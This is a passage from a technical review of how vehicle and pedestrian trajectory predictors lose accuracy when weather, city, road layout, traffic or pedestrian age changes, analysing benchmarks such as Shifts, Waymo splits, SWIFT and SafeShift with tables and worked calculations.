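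More data also made forecasts less dependent on irrelevant agents. In the MultiPath++ experiment, deleting those agents changed the error by 37% when the model had trained on 10% of the data, and by 25% when it had trained on all of it. Model size is a less reliable guide to performance when designs differ. MultiPath++ had the most parameters of the three designs Roelofs and colleagues tested, but it was also the most sensitive to deletions among the versions that forecast only the ego vehicle. In Navarro and colleagues' random split, Wayformer had a smaller final error (2.3 metres) than a version of MTR with nearly twice as many parameters (3.3 metres).

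The Waymo results also suggest a limit. The loss followed the curve

L(C) = a · Cᵇ + L∞

where C is the computing used for training, a and b are fitted constants, and b is negative. The first term shrinks as C grows, but L∞ does not. A curve with this constant fitted the results much better than one without it, and the researchers think they may be close to the limit. It could reflect real unpredictability in traffic, or the limited size and variety of the data. They also suspect that the restricted inputs contribute. Their models received the usual tracks, map and traffic-light states, but not the weather.

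In the kerb example, the loss could fall from 0.513 to 0.506 only if the model received weather data, so that difference would be part of L∞. The difference is only about 1% of the loss, so a developer could easily overlook it in a scaling curve, even though the forecasts for wet days were badly wrong.

How much data can help therefore depends on the cause of the error:

| Cause | More recordings of the same kind | What would help more |
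|---|---|---|
| Rare behaviour | Help, but with diminishing returns | Recordings chosen because they contain it |
| Misleading cues | Help, but don't remove the problem | Scenes in which the cue and the outcome come apart |
| Familiar speeds and road layouts | Help little if they come from the same streets | Recordings from other places, or a forecast that starts from the observed speed |
| Misplaced confidence | Help only where they make new situations familiar | A separate check for unfamiliar inputs |
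| Hidden weather | Don't help | An input that reveals the weather, together with wet recordings |

Adding recordings made in the rain, without giving the model weather as an input, only shifts the average it learns. If half the training scenes were rainy, the model in the example would learn a crossing probability of 35%. That would be 15 points too low in the rain, instead of 29, but also 15 points too high on dry days, when the car would brake for people who were going to wait.

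With a weather input, the model can learn the two rates separately, but it still needs enough rainy cases. Estimating a 50% crossing rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 comparable cases in the rain. If 3.1% of recordings are rainy, a developer would have to collect about 12,400 cases in all weathers. Without the weather input, the model would still estimate 21% even with a million cases.

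The Shifts data already has the necessary labels for vehicles, although Malinin and colleagues intended them for analysing results rather than building models. A label that distinguishes rain from no rain would solve only part of the problem, because the model would still average over drizzle and downpours. These slowed walkers by different amounts in the Hong Kong experiment.

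## How much accuracy is lost when weather and city change?

In the Shifts test, a predictor trained on dry days in Moscow had average errors 31% larger in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, where some of the scenes were wet. Most of that increase probably came from the change of city. A study of a single route in different weather found final errors 8 to 13% larger in rain than in sunshine, but its models had also trained on rainy drives. Neither result is specific to pedestrians.

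### Training in Moscow, testing elsewhere

Malinin and colleagues took the Shifts scenes from eight months of driving by Yandex's self-driving cars. There are 600,000 ten-second scenes, totaling 1,667 hours, and each has tags for place, season, time of day and precipitation. Moscow accounts for 85% of the scenes. The rest come from Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, Modiin and Tel Aviv in Israel, and Ann Arbor in the United States.

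The standard split keeps Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor for the final test:

| Set | Places | Precipitation | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | None | 388,406 |
| Development, in-distribution | Moscow | None | 27,036 |
| Development, shifted | Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis | None, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Final test, in-distribution | Moscow | None | 26,865 |
| Final test, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | None, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

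The two baseline designs are BC (behavioural cloning, which learns to imitate recorded driving) and DIM. Both receive an overhead image of the area around a vehicle, with one pixel per square metre. It shows the map and the state of nearby road users at the present moment only. Each system then proposes up to five paths for the next five seconds. These are the errors of the closest path in the final test, in metres:

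| System | minADE, Moscow | minADE, new cities | Rise | minFDE, Moscow | minFDE, new cities | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one model | 0.829 | 1.084 | 31% | 1.733 | 2.420 | 40% |
| BC, five models | 0.777 | 1.014 | 31% | 1.636 | 2.278 | 39% |
| DIM, one model | 0.759 | 0.942 | 24% | 1.511 | 1.983 | 31% |
| DIM, five models | 0.728 | 0.918 | 26% | 1.493 | 2.000 | 34% |

In a group of five models, each proposes ten paths, all five score every proposal, and the group keeps the five paths with the best average score. For BC, this cut the average error by about 6% in both Moscow and the new cities, so the relative gap between them hardly changed. The group's error in the new cities was still well above a single model's error in Moscow.

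The likelihood score, cNLL, worsened by 64% for the single BC model, from 60.2 to 98.8, while the distance error rose by 31%. cNLL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so errors 31% longer would raise it by about 70% on their own. The worse score is therefore not evidence that the models also became worse at judging which path was likely.

The loss depends on the new conditions. On the shifted development scenes, the single BC model's average error rose by only 17%, from 0.818 to 0.960 metres. The loss also depends on the model's design, since DIM lost less accuracy than BC in both tests. These are simple models from 2021 that don't use the five seconds of history, so a current transformer might lose more or less.

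### How much of the loss could be due to weather?

Malinin and colleagues do not break the errors down by weather. Their scene counts do, however, set a limit on how many of the shifted test scenes can have been wet:

| Step | Calculation | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scenes with rain, sleet or snow, all six places | 1,751 + 990 + 2,985 | 5,726 |
| Moscow evaluation scenes with precipitation | 30,534 − 26,865 | 3,669 |
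| Evaluation scenes with precipitation outside Moscow | 5,726 − 3,669 | 2,057 |

At most 2,057 of the 9,939 shifted test scenes (21%) had precipitation, which in some scenes was snow or sleet. The number may be lower because some of the 2,057 may come from Skolkovo, Innopolis or Modiin, which are not in the final test.

Most of the 31% increase in average error seems to come from the change of city. If changing city had no effect, the dry scenes in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor would have the same average error as dry Moscow, 0.829 metres. The wet scenes would then need an average error of about 2.1 metres, two and a half times the dry figure, to bring the overall average up to 1.084 metres. If precipitation instead raised errors by half, it would add only about 10% to the overall average. Both calculations count every scene equally, although some contain more vehicles than others.

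A change of city involves several changes at once. *Introducing the Shifts Challenge*, by OATML, the Oxford research group that helped to organise a contest on the data, lists road geometry, traffic laws and driver etiquette among them. It also notes that some scenes in Tel Aviv closely resemble Moscow, while an extremely crowded street in Moscow may be unfamiliar to a model trained on data from that city. An average over a whole city therefore includes both familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

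Yandex's data preparation could also hide some of the effect of weather. Yandex removed scenes in which the car detected a failure in any onboard system or the recorded tracks were physically impossible, such as vehicles passing through each other. The baselines were then scored only on vehicles whose position the car had recorded at all 25 future time steps. If heavy rain makes a sensor fail or a tracker lose a vehicle, the hardest wet cases are left out, and the test understates how much accuracy is lost when rain interferes with the sensors.

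### Wet Moscow against dry Moscow

The labels allow a cleaner test, because the standard split leaves out every wet scene from Moscow. The training part of the data contains 450,504 Moscow scenes, of which 388,406 are dry and 62,098 have precipitation. At least 10,314 of the wet Moscow scenes are rainy, because the training part has 15,618 rainy scenes and only 5,304 scenes with any precipitation outside Moscow.

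A researcher could take a model trained on dry scenes from Moscow and compare its errors on unseen dry scenes with its errors on these wet scenes. Road layout, traffic law and most driving habits would stay the same because the city would not change. Rain and snow would need separate results. The wet and dry scenes should also match in season, time of day and number of vehicles, so that differences in these are not mistaken for the effect of weather. The manoeuvre tags, which mark turns, stops and changes of speed, would allow the researcher to compare errors on the same manoeuvres in wet and dry conditions.

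A second model trained on both wet and dry scenes, and a third that also receives the precipitation label, would help explain any loss of accuracy. If the second model did much better than the first on rainy scenes, the first had lost accuracy because it lacked wet examples. If the third did better still, the tracks and map had not contained enough information about the weather, as in the kerb example. The results would apply only to vehicles in the difficult scenes that Yandex selected.

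Malinin and colleagues supply software for splitting the data in other ways. The test answers and labels should also be available, since Yandex Research's official contest page, *Shifts Challenge*, gave 30 November 2021 as their release date. The published baselines and the contest both used the standard split, so neither separates wet weather in Moscow from dry weather.

### The Shifts Challenge

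The contest ran from July to November 2021 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants trained on the standard split, then had two weeks to tune their systems once the final test scenes were out. The ranking score combined accuracy with the quality of each model's uncertainty estimates, on familiar and shifted scenes together. Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, list the results. Lower is better in every column:

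| Entry | Ranking score | cNLL | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Weighted ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (BC, five models) | 10.57 | 65.1 | 0.824 | 1.764 | 1.082 |
| 1st, SBTeam | 2.57 | 15.7 | 0.526 | 1.016 | 1.850 |
| 2nd, Alexey and Dmitry | 2.62 | 15.6 | 0.495 | 0.936 | 1.326 |
| 3rd, Tseng and colleagues | 8.64 | 61.9 | 0.799 | 1.719 | 1.017 |

The top two entries cut the baseline's minADE by 36% and 40%. But their weighted errors were higher than the baseline's, by 71% for the winner. This fits the earlier finding that the weighted error penalises a model for covering several possible futures.

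These scores are not enough to tell whether the winners coped better with new cities. The shifted scenes make up only about a fifth of the combined average, judging by the baseline's errors of 0.777 metres in Moscow, 1.014 in the new cities and 0.824 combined. If a team had matched the baseline in Moscow and done equally well in the new cities, its combined error would still have been 0.777 metres. Even with perfect forecasts in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, it would have been about 0.62. The top two teams had lower errors than that, so they must have made large improvements in dry Moscow as well.

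While developing their entry, Tseng and colleagues reported separate results for Moscow and the shifted scenes, on sets with the same numbers of scenes as the two development sets. Their version of the BC baseline had an average error 7% lower on the shifted scenes than in Moscow, whereas the version trained by Malinin and colleagues had an error 17% higher. Tseng and colleagues then replaced the image-recognition network, added attention and changed the training loss. These changes cut the error by 30% in Moscow but only 19% on the shifted scenes, leaving it 8% higher on the shifted scenes. The disagreement between the two baselines is a reason to distrust any estimate of the gap based on one trained model.

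### The same road in different weather

Xia, Nino and colleagues, in *SWIFT*, held the road constant. They used Ithaca365, a dataset of repeated drives along one 15-kilometre route through countryside, highway, town and a university campus. They took eight drives in each of four conditions (sun, rain, snow and night), trained on three-quarters of each drive and tested on the rest. The table shows how far the likeliest path was from the truth after four seconds, in metres:

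| Model | Sun | Night | Snow | Rain | Rise from sun to rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 1.98 | 2.14 | 2.22 | 2.24 | 13% |
| Trajectron++ | 2.84 | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.11 | 9% |
| AgentFormer | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.97 | 3.01 | 8% |
| Social-LSTM | 3.57 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 9% |
| FQA | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.42 | 3.41 | 12% |

All five models did worse in rain than in sunshine. This is more striking if traffic was slower in the rain, because errors in metres are normally smaller when vehicles cover less ground.

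But a quarter of the training drives were in rain, so the 8 to 13% measures how much harder wet traffic is to predict for a model that has already trained on it. A model trained only on dry roads could lose more accuracy. Eight drives per condition is also a small sample, so a few unusually busy days might account for part of the difference. The results pool vehicles with pedestrians, so the pedestrian error could have changed by much more or much less than the average.

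SWIFT is also one of the few predictors that can respond to the weather directly. It uses camera images instead of a map. A classifier estimates from the images whether the scene is sunny, rainy, snowy or dark, and the rest of the network uses that estimate to forecast. Adding the images to a version of Trajectron++ without a map cut the final error across all conditions from 2.96 to 2.66 metres, and adding the weather classifier cut it to 2.39 metres.

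Xia and colleagues call SWIFT robust because its average error in rain and snow was only about 3% above its average for all conditions. But its final error rose by a larger percentage from sun to rain than any other model's. SWIFT's final error was 30% lower than Trajectron++'s in sunshine and 28% lower in rain, so its advantage was not greater in rain.

The weather estimate could still have helped, even in sunshine, because without it the model would average over all four conditions. Xia and colleagues did not report the classifier's effect for each kind of weather, which would be needed to separate this benefit from the general benefit of images.

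Simulations show a larger loss of accuracy in rain, but their figures are harder to trust. In *CARLA-Round*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated vehicles at one roundabout in five kinds of weather and five levels of traffic. Their best model's average error was 0.28 metres on a clear day. It was 11% higher on a wet road, 21% higher in soft rain and 50% higher in hard rain, where it reached 0.42 metres.

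The researchers programmed the drivers' response themselves, slowing traffic by 8, 12 and 20% in those three conditions. The simulator also recorded every position to within a centimetre, so sensor error contributed nothing to the loss. The test set contained only 68 trajectories, about 14 for each kind of weather, so a few awkward manoeuvres could produce much of the 50%. As in Ithaca, the training data included every kind of weather in the test.

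Traffic density had a larger effect in the same simulation. The error doubled from 0.24 metres at the emptiest roundabout to 0.48 metres at the busiest. If real roads are busier in the rain, simply comparing wet and dry days would overstate the effect of the weather, because the extra traffic would also add errors. The Moscow test should therefore match scenes by the number of vehicles.

*Beyond the Camera* (2026) tested models that forecast future camera, thermal and lidar frames, and kept one kind of weather, light snow, out of their training data. In light snow, the thermal and lidar forecasts were still better than repeating an earlier frame, and the camera forecasts were better on one of two measures of image quality. In heavy rain, neither the camera nor the thermal model was clearly better than repetition on the standard measure of pixel accuracy. The light-snow results come from only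 five or six sequences, and a model that forecasts images accurately may not accurately forecast where a person will walk.

### Pedestrians

We found no test that isolates the effect of rain on pedestrian forecasts. The closest is a virtual-reality experiment with snow, described in *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles* (Kalatian and Farooq, 2021). In it, 180 people in Toronto and nearby Markham wore headsets and crossed a simulated street, away from any junction, when they felt it was safe. The researchers varied the weather (snowy or clear), time of day, traffic and road, and collected 3,276 crossings. They then trained a recurrent network on each person's position, head direction and distance from the approaching car, along with a description of the conditions.

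Snow was among the conditions associated with larger forecast errors. However, the participants were not cold and the floor was not slippery, so the snow could affect only what they saw. The network had trained on snowy crossings and received the weather as an input, so the result again concerns how hard the crossings were to predict rather than how the network handles unfamiliar weather.

The experiment was also a weak test of whether such inputs help. When the network forecast the rest of a crossing from its first part, adding a description of the conditions reduced the error on the test crossings by 1 to 17%. The same description made the forecasts worse in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data. It also covered road type, speed limit, lane width and traffic, so the improvement on the test crossings can't be credited to the weather.

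*Hazy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Physical Priors and Graph-Mamba* (2025) adds artificial haze to the ETH/UCY recordings, reducing the visible distance from about 140 metres to 70, 45 or 30. The people in the recordings still walk as they did in clear air, so this test can show errors caused by poorer images, but not errors caused by people moving differently in haze.

Researchers would struggle to find enough cases to test pedestrian predictions in real rain. Kalatian and Farooq searched four driving datasets for people crossing away from junctions and signals. Among the 23,056 pedestrians in Waymo's sensor recordings, they found 55 possible cases. If 3% of those were in rain, the same share as in the Shifts scenes, that would be one or two cases.

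Researchers would also have to find out which scenes were wet. Navarro and colleagues note that weather and time of day "are not generally available in trajectory-based driving datasets", which makes Shifts an exception. They suggest that aviation data would allow such tests, but aircraft movements would reveal little about pedestrians. Kalatian and Farooq add that nuScenes covers several kinds of weather, but researchers have to work out the weather in each scene from the images.

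A classifier could label scenes by weather, but not reliably enough on its own. SWIFT's classifier recognised 91% of rainy scenes and 98% of sunny ones, and was least accurate on light rain and sleet. If 3% of the scenes in a dataset were rainy and the rest sunny, and the classifier labelled every sunny scene it got wrong as rain, about 41% of the scenes labelled as rain would be dry. Someone would still need to check those labels by eye.

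## How much accuracy is lost when the street, the traffic or the people change?

When researchers kept one kind of Waymo scene out of training and tested models on it, final errors rose by an average of 11 to 21%. Moving a model to another dataset or junction raised errors by 36 to 265%. Errors were also larger for children than for adults in most tests, though the recordings contain very few children. None of these tests isolates the effect of rain.

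Part of each rise in error may occur because the new scene is inherently harder to predict. A crowded junction is hard to predict even for a model trained on thousands of them. Training on more varied recordings can make such scenes familiar to a model, but what people will do in them remains uncertain.

### One set of recordings, three tests

Navarro and colleagues made three deliberate splits of the Waymo scenes, changing only the rule for choosing the test scenes. Each test set contained 15% of the scenes.

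For the first test, the researchers held out the scenes with the most road users labeled irrelevant by the human labelers described earlier. They then deleted those road users from the input, so the models faced unusually empty streets. An appendix to the paper describes the test as measuring how well models cope with crowds of irrelevant road users, which does not match this procedure.

The held-out scenes in the second test were the 15% that scored highest for danger that the ego vehicle has to anticipate. A scene scores highly if, for example, several vehicles are about to cross the ego vehicle's path.

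In the third test, the researchers held out the most distinctive road layouts. They grouped the networks of points that represent the maps by calculating how heat would spread through each one, because networks of similar shape give similar numbers. They then trained the models on complicated streets and tested them on simple, mostly straight ones.

The table shows how much each model's final error, for the closest of six paths, rose from the validation scenes to the test scenes:

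| Model | Random split | Irrelevant road users removed | High danger | Unusual road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (vehicle's own track only) | 1% | 12% | 3% | −5% |
| AutoBot | −1% | 27% | 21% | 37% |
| SceneTransformer | 1% | 23% | 8% | 17% |
| Wayformer | 1% | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| MTR | 0% | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| Average | 1% | 21% | 11% | 13% |

The baseline never receives other road users, so deleting them cannot change its forecasts. Its error still rose by 12% in that test, which suggests that vehicles in the busiest scenes move in ways that are harder to extrapolate. Perhaps half of the transformers' loss of 21 to 27% therefore comes from the scenes rather than the deletions. The road-layout test isolates unfamiliarity better, because only the transformers got worse. The baseline is an imperfect measure of scene difficulty, because it is also a trained model and some movements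 may have been unfamiliar to it too.

In the high-danger test, the collision rate rose by 26% on average, with increases ranging from 8% for the baseline to 45% for AutoBot. In the other two tests the rate fell, by 22% where the researchers had deleted road users and by 5% on the unusual layouts. The 22% fall probably doesn't mean the forecasts were safer, because deleting road users leaves fewer of them to collide with.

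### Separating unfamiliar scenes from hard ones

Let E(A, B) be the error of a model trained on scenes of type A and tested on scenes of type B. Most studies report the rise E(A, B) − E(A, A), which splits into two parts:

E(A, B) − E(A, A) = [E(A, B) − E(B, B)] + [E(B, B) − E(A, A)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same test scenes, so it measures the error added by training on a different type of scene. The second measures how much harder B is to predict than A when each model is trained on the type it is tested on. Separating the two requires E(B, B), the error of a model trained and tested on type B.

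Xu and colleagues tested their MoCAR system on Argoverse 2 and the older Argoverse 1 dataset. When trained on Argoverse 2, MoCAR had a final error of 1.17 metres on that dataset and 1.24 metres on Argoverse 1, an apparent increase of only 6%. But a version trained on Argoverse 1 had an error of 0.91 metres there, so training on Argoverse 2 instead increased the error by 0.33 metres, or 36%. The usual comparison of one model's errors on both datasets greatly understates this increase because Argoverse 1 is the easier test, with a horizon of three seconds instead of six.

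For DeMo, training on the other dataset cost much more:

| Model | Final error on Argoverse 1, trained on Argoverse 1 | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAR | 0.91 m | 1.24 m | 36% |
| DeMo | 0.90 m | 2.03 m | 126% |

The two systems had tied on the Argoverse 2 test set, so their benchmark results did not predict this difference. However, Argoverse 1 supplies two seconds of history instead of five, and it gives only positions, so Xu and colleagues had to calculate speeds and headings from smoothed tracks. Some of the loss may come from these changes to the input rather than from the streets or the drivers.

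Error can also be much higher in some conditions even when they are familiar to the model. MoCAR's training data included turns, but its final error on Argoverse 2 was still nearly twice as large in sharp turns as elsewhere. If a researcher held out every sharp turn from training and found a similar gap, they could not attribute it to the missing examples.

Navarro and colleagues do not report E(B, B), but they could calculate it with little extra work. They also trained every model on a random split, and the overlap they report between test sets implies that about 1,000 scenes from each special test set are also in the random test set. The errors of the models trained on the random split would show how hard those scenes are for a model trained on similar ones.

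### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues combine their results into two scores. Both compare a model's errors with a reference, on the validation scenes and on the test scenes. For each error measure m, the score is

√( (m of reference ÷ m of model, validation) × (m of reference ÷ m of model, test) )

They average this over five error measures and then over the three tests. The reference is the simple baseline for the quality score and the same model's result on the random split for the stability score. A score above 1 means the model had smaller errors than the reference.

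In the high-danger test, for example, Wayformer's quality is about 5.0 on final error alone. Its quality on collision rate is only 0.87, because it had a worse collision rate than the baseline, and this helps to bring its average down to 3.26.

These are the averages over the three tests, calculated from the published scores for each test:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
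| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The rankings for accuracy and stability are almost the reverse of each other, mainly because the same increase in error is a smaller percentage of a larger initial error. An extra half metre is 25% of a 2-metre error but only 5% of a 10-metre error. The baseline also ignores the map and the other road users, so changes to them don't affect its predictions. A model could still lead on both scores, and five models are too few to establish a general rule. Stability alone is a poor guide for developers, since the most stable predictor here is also the least accurate.

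The stability score can exceed 1 even when a model does worse on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. Wayformer scored 1.03 in the high-danger test, although its final error was 11% higher on the test scenes. The validation scenes were easier because the dangerous ones had been held out, and Wayformer's error on them was 2.11 metres, compared with 2.31 metres for validation on the random split. Its error on the dangerous scenes was 2.36 metres, close to the 2.33 metres that the version trained on the random split had on random test scenes. Most of Wayformer's 11% increase therefore reflects easy validation scenes rather than poor forecasts of dangerous ones.

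Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. They also cut MTR from 60 million parameters to 27 million to save computing, so its results may not hold for the full system. AutoBot's average error is suspiciously close to its final error. On the random split the two were 2.48 and 2.52 metres, whereas the other models' average error was less than 40% of their final error. In the high-danger test, AutoBot's average error was even larger than its final error. Either its predicted paths go badly wrong in the middle or the calculation contains a mistake. Both robustness scores include the average error, so a mistake would affect them too.

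### Collisions that did not happen

The danger score comes from *SafeShift*, an earlier project in which Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) looked for dangerous situations in ordinary recordings, which contain very few crashes. They reasoned that a scene may look calm only because someone reacted in time. For example, a driver who brakes early for a cyclist leaves a smooth track.

Their method first scores each road user's recorded movement with a weighted sum of the most extreme values of quantities such as speed, acceleration and time to collision. It then scores a "what if" version, in which that road user continues along the lane at a constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while the others move as recorded. The method keeps the higher of the two scores. In the cyclist example, the driver who doesn't brake comes dangerously close, so the scene gets a high score. The scene's score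 gives more weight to road users near the agents that the model must forecast.

The researchers held out the top-scoring 20% of about 170,000 Waymo scenes. They tested MTR and A-VRNN, an older recurrent predictor:

| Measure | Ordinary scenes | High-scoring scenes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, final error | 1.59 m | 1.59 m | 0% |
| MTR, collisions per predicted path | 0.044 | 0.100 | +127% |
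| A-VRNN, final error | 5.26 m | 5.55 m | +6% |
| A-VRNN, collisions per predicted path | 0.042 | 0.099 | +136% |
| Recorded tracks, collisions per path | 0.005 | 0.017 | +240% |

MTR's collision rate more than doubled while its final error stayed the same, so a developer who checked only distance would have found no problem. But the last row suggests that the scenes are harder, not just unfamiliar. Even the recorded tracks overlapped more than three times as often, probably because people passed close enough for the measure to count contact. When people are this close together, a predicted path that is 1.6 metres off is more likely to run into someone, however many similar scenes the model has trained on.

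The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how the researchers define the shift. When they instead held out groups of scenes with similar roads and tracks, MTR's final error rose by 3% but its collision rate fell by 15%.

Stoler and colleagues also tried a three-part remedy. They gave dangerous scenes more weight in training, supplied the model with a "what if" score calculated from the history, and trained it to assign the highest probability to the path with the fewest collisions. In the high-scoring scenes, this cut collisions by 14% for MTR and 6% for A-VRNN. A-VRNN's final error also fell, but MTR's rose from 1.59 to 1.91 metres. Without the collision training, the weighting and the extra input did not help MTR and raised its collision rate by 3%.

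The remedy reduced collisions by about the same proportion in ordinary scenes as in dangerous ones. MTR's collision rate in ordinary scenes fell from 0.044 to 0.037, and its rate in dangerous scenes was about 2.3 times the ordinary rate both before and after the remedy. The remedy therefore made the forecasts more cautious in general but no more robust to the shift.

### Familiar elements in new combinations

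A model may have trained on many left turns and on many cyclists approaching from the right, but never on both together. Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) tested this kind of shift on Waymo data in *LongComp*.

Each agent had two descriptions, both based only on its history. One covered the agent's own situation, such as its speed, lane and distance from the nearest crosswalk. The other covered the traffic around it, such as how fast the nearest road users were approaching and whether they would reach a shared point at the same time. A neural network compressed the descriptions, and a clustering method sorted each set into 11 types, giving 121 possible combinations of own situation and surrounding traffic for each kind of agent.

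In the "closed-world" test, both halves of a combination appear in training but never together. In the "open-world" test, at least one half never appears in training. MTR's error was 5.0% higher than on familiar combinations in the first test and 14.7% higher in the second. So the model predicted fairly well on new combinations of familiar elements, but its error rose about three times as much when an element was entirely new.

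The researchers balanced these errors for difficulty, so these percentages should reflect it less than the earlier ones do. They measured difficulty as the distance between the agent's true position and the one predicted by a simple Kalman filter, which assumes steady movement. A pedestrian who keeps walking at the same pace has a difficulty near zero. One who was standing at the kerb and is 5.6 metres away four seconds later has a difficulty of about 5.6 metres. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) use the same measure in *UniTraj* to separate easy cases from hard ones. The balancing matters in the open-world test because the researchers deliberately held out the most difficult types of situation. It only partially corrects for difficulty, because one movement may be easier to predict from the map and the traffic than another with the same filter error.

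Their method adds a small network that selects which parts of the predictor process each scene, and trains the predictor to estimate each scene's difficulty. This cut the loss from new combinations by nearly half, to 2.8%, and the loss from new elements by less than a quarter, to 11.5%. It also improved accuracy on familiar combinations by 4.0% and 1.2% in the two cases.

Rain might cause both kinds of shift. Slow traffic and long gaps also occur on dry days, though perhaps not in the same combinations. But a car sliding through a junction may not appear in dry recordings at all. This is an inference, because the Waymo data has no weather labels to check it against.

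### Other datasets and other junctions

A model may do badly on another company's recordings because of how that company records traffic. For example, map points are about 1 metre apart in nuScenes but about half a metre apart in Waymo. Feng and colleagues therefore converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo to a common format, with the same scene length, map-point spacing and list of inputs, before comparing them. They tested only vehicle forecasts.

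Accuracy still dropped significantly when the researchers moved AutoBot, MTR and Wayformer from one dataset to another, so the difference in format doesn't fully explain the drop. Training on all the datasets together, with more than 2 million samples from 15 cities, improved accuracy enough to put their model first on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time. They conclude that a dataset's size and variety both affect how well a model transfers.

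Shao and colleagues compared six individual junctions. They trained a graph-based predictor at each one and tested it at all six, with a horizon of three seconds. The average errors, in metres, are for groups of five models trained and tested at the same junction:

| Junction | Country | Traffic lights | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SinD | China | Yes | 0.389 |
| GL | United States | No | 0.591 |
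| VA | Bulgaria | Yes | 0.615 |
| EP0 | United States | No | 0.745 |
| EP1 | United States | No | 0.775 |
| MA | United States | No | 0.811 |

At the SinD junction in Tianjin, single models trained elsewhere had errors of 0.8 to 1.5 metres, 95 to 265% higher than the local model's error of about 0.4 metres. Groups of five models did somewhat better, but the worst group trained elsewhere still had an error 221% higher than the local group's.

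This rise comes from unfamiliarity rather than difficulty, because SinD is an easy junction. Many of its road users are stopped at a red light, and the average error there across all the models was the lowest of the six. The low starting error also makes the percentage increases look large.

GL and MA had the highest errors across all the models, but apparently for different reasons. At MA even the local model did badly, so the traffic there seems hard to predict. At GL the local model had the second-lowest error in the table, which suggests that models from elsewhere did badly there mainly because the traffic differed from their training data. But GL also provided more training data than most other locations, which may have helped its local model. A fair comparison would train every model on the same number of tracks.

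Part of the loss may come from differences between the cameras. Drones recorded five of the junctions, while roadside cameras recorded VA. Models trained at VA transferred worst, and Shao and colleagues suggest this is because its tracks are noisier and its dataset is smaller. The results combine pedestrians with vehicles and cyclists, so they don't show how much accuracy the models lost for pedestrians alone.

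The Tartu test described earlier comes closest to measuring this loss of accuracy for pedestrians. Four models trained on older pedestrian datasets did worse than a constant-velocity prediction when each model made a single guess. The test didn't include versions of the models trained in Tartu, so it can't show how much of the error came from the change of location. The next two sections cover remedies that researchers have tested across several pedestrian scenes.

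### Children, older people and rule-breakers

The people on a street can change even if the street does not. *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems for Promoting Pedestrian Safety* (Xu and Wang, 2025) compared forecasts for children (up to 14), adults (15 to 64) and older people. It used three sets of recordings from cameras on cars: JAAD (mostly from Kremenchuk, Ukraine), PIE (Toronto) and TITAN (Tokyo). The predictors, BiTraP and SGNet, used half a second of movement to forecast the next 1.5 seconds.

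The researchers measured the squared error of the box around each person in the image, which exaggerates differences. The last column below converts their figures to a typical distance by taking square roots:

| Dataset | Model | Group | Squared error, compared with adults | Typical distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | BiTraP (one path) | Children | +23% | +11% |
| PIE | BiTraP (one path) | Children | +217% | +78% |
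| TITAN | BiTraP (one path) | Children | +25% | +12% |
| PIE | SGNet | Children | +254% | +88% |
| PIE | SGNet | Older people | +42% | +19% |

The very large figures for PIE come from a small number of children. Children make up 0.9% of its 1,835 pedestrians, or about 17 people, and the test used only some of them. A few extreme errors could produce most of the difference, and many comparisons between children and adults were not statistically significant.

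The evidence for older people is stronger but inconsistent. On PIE and TITAN, the differences in accuracy between older people and other adults were highly significant for every model. The significance is probably overstated, because the researchers cut each person's movement into overlapping pieces and the test treats those pieces as independent. On JAAD, all the models forecast older people more accurately than other adults. Xu and Wang retrained the models using only pedestrians with age labels, found the same result and attributed it to chance. They found little difference in accuracy between men and women.

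Errors measured in an image also depend on distance, since the same step covers more of the picture when a person is close to the camera. If the children in a dataset tended to be nearer the camera than the adults, the errors for children would be larger even if the forecasts were equally good. Measuring errors in metres would avoid this problem.

Children tend to move more erratically than adults, and they are rare in the training data. Either or both could make models less accurate at predicting their movements. To separate these effects, researchers could train one model with very few children and another with as many children as adults, keeping the total number of people the same, and test both on the same children. Any error that remained in the second model would reflect how unpredictable children are. PIE and TITAN together contain fewer than 150 children, so this experiment would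 require new recordings.

Behaviour can also differ within one group of road users. In Tianjin, Shao and colleagues found larger errors for vehicles that ran a red or yellow light than for those that obeyed the signals. Bad weather made pedestrians in the Toronto study obey signals less often, so it might also make forecasts for pedestrians less accurate, but nobody in these studies measured forecast errors for pedestrians who cross on red.

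## Can a predictor be trained to cope with conditions it has never seen?

Training can partly prepare a predictor for conditions it has never seen. Some methods help it lose less accuracy on unfamiliar streets without using any data from those streets, an approach called domain generalisation. In one test, a change of coordinates cut the rise in final error on new road shapes from 14.5% to 1.9%. The next section covers methods that do use data from the new setting.

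Each method assumes that something stays the same everywhere, such as how cars follow their lanes or how steadily people walk. Only some of these assumptions still hold in rain. None of the methods can infer a change in behaviour if nothing in the input indicates it.

### Making different roads look alike

A car on a bend and a car on a straight road can both keep to their lanes, yet their tracks look different on a map. In *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) removed this difference by measuring each position along and across the lane. They assume that drivers move relative to their lane in much the same way whatever the lane's shape.

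Their method picks the lane centreline that best matches the car's past track in position and shape. For each position x, it finds the nearest point q on that centreline and computes two numbers, called Frenet coordinates:

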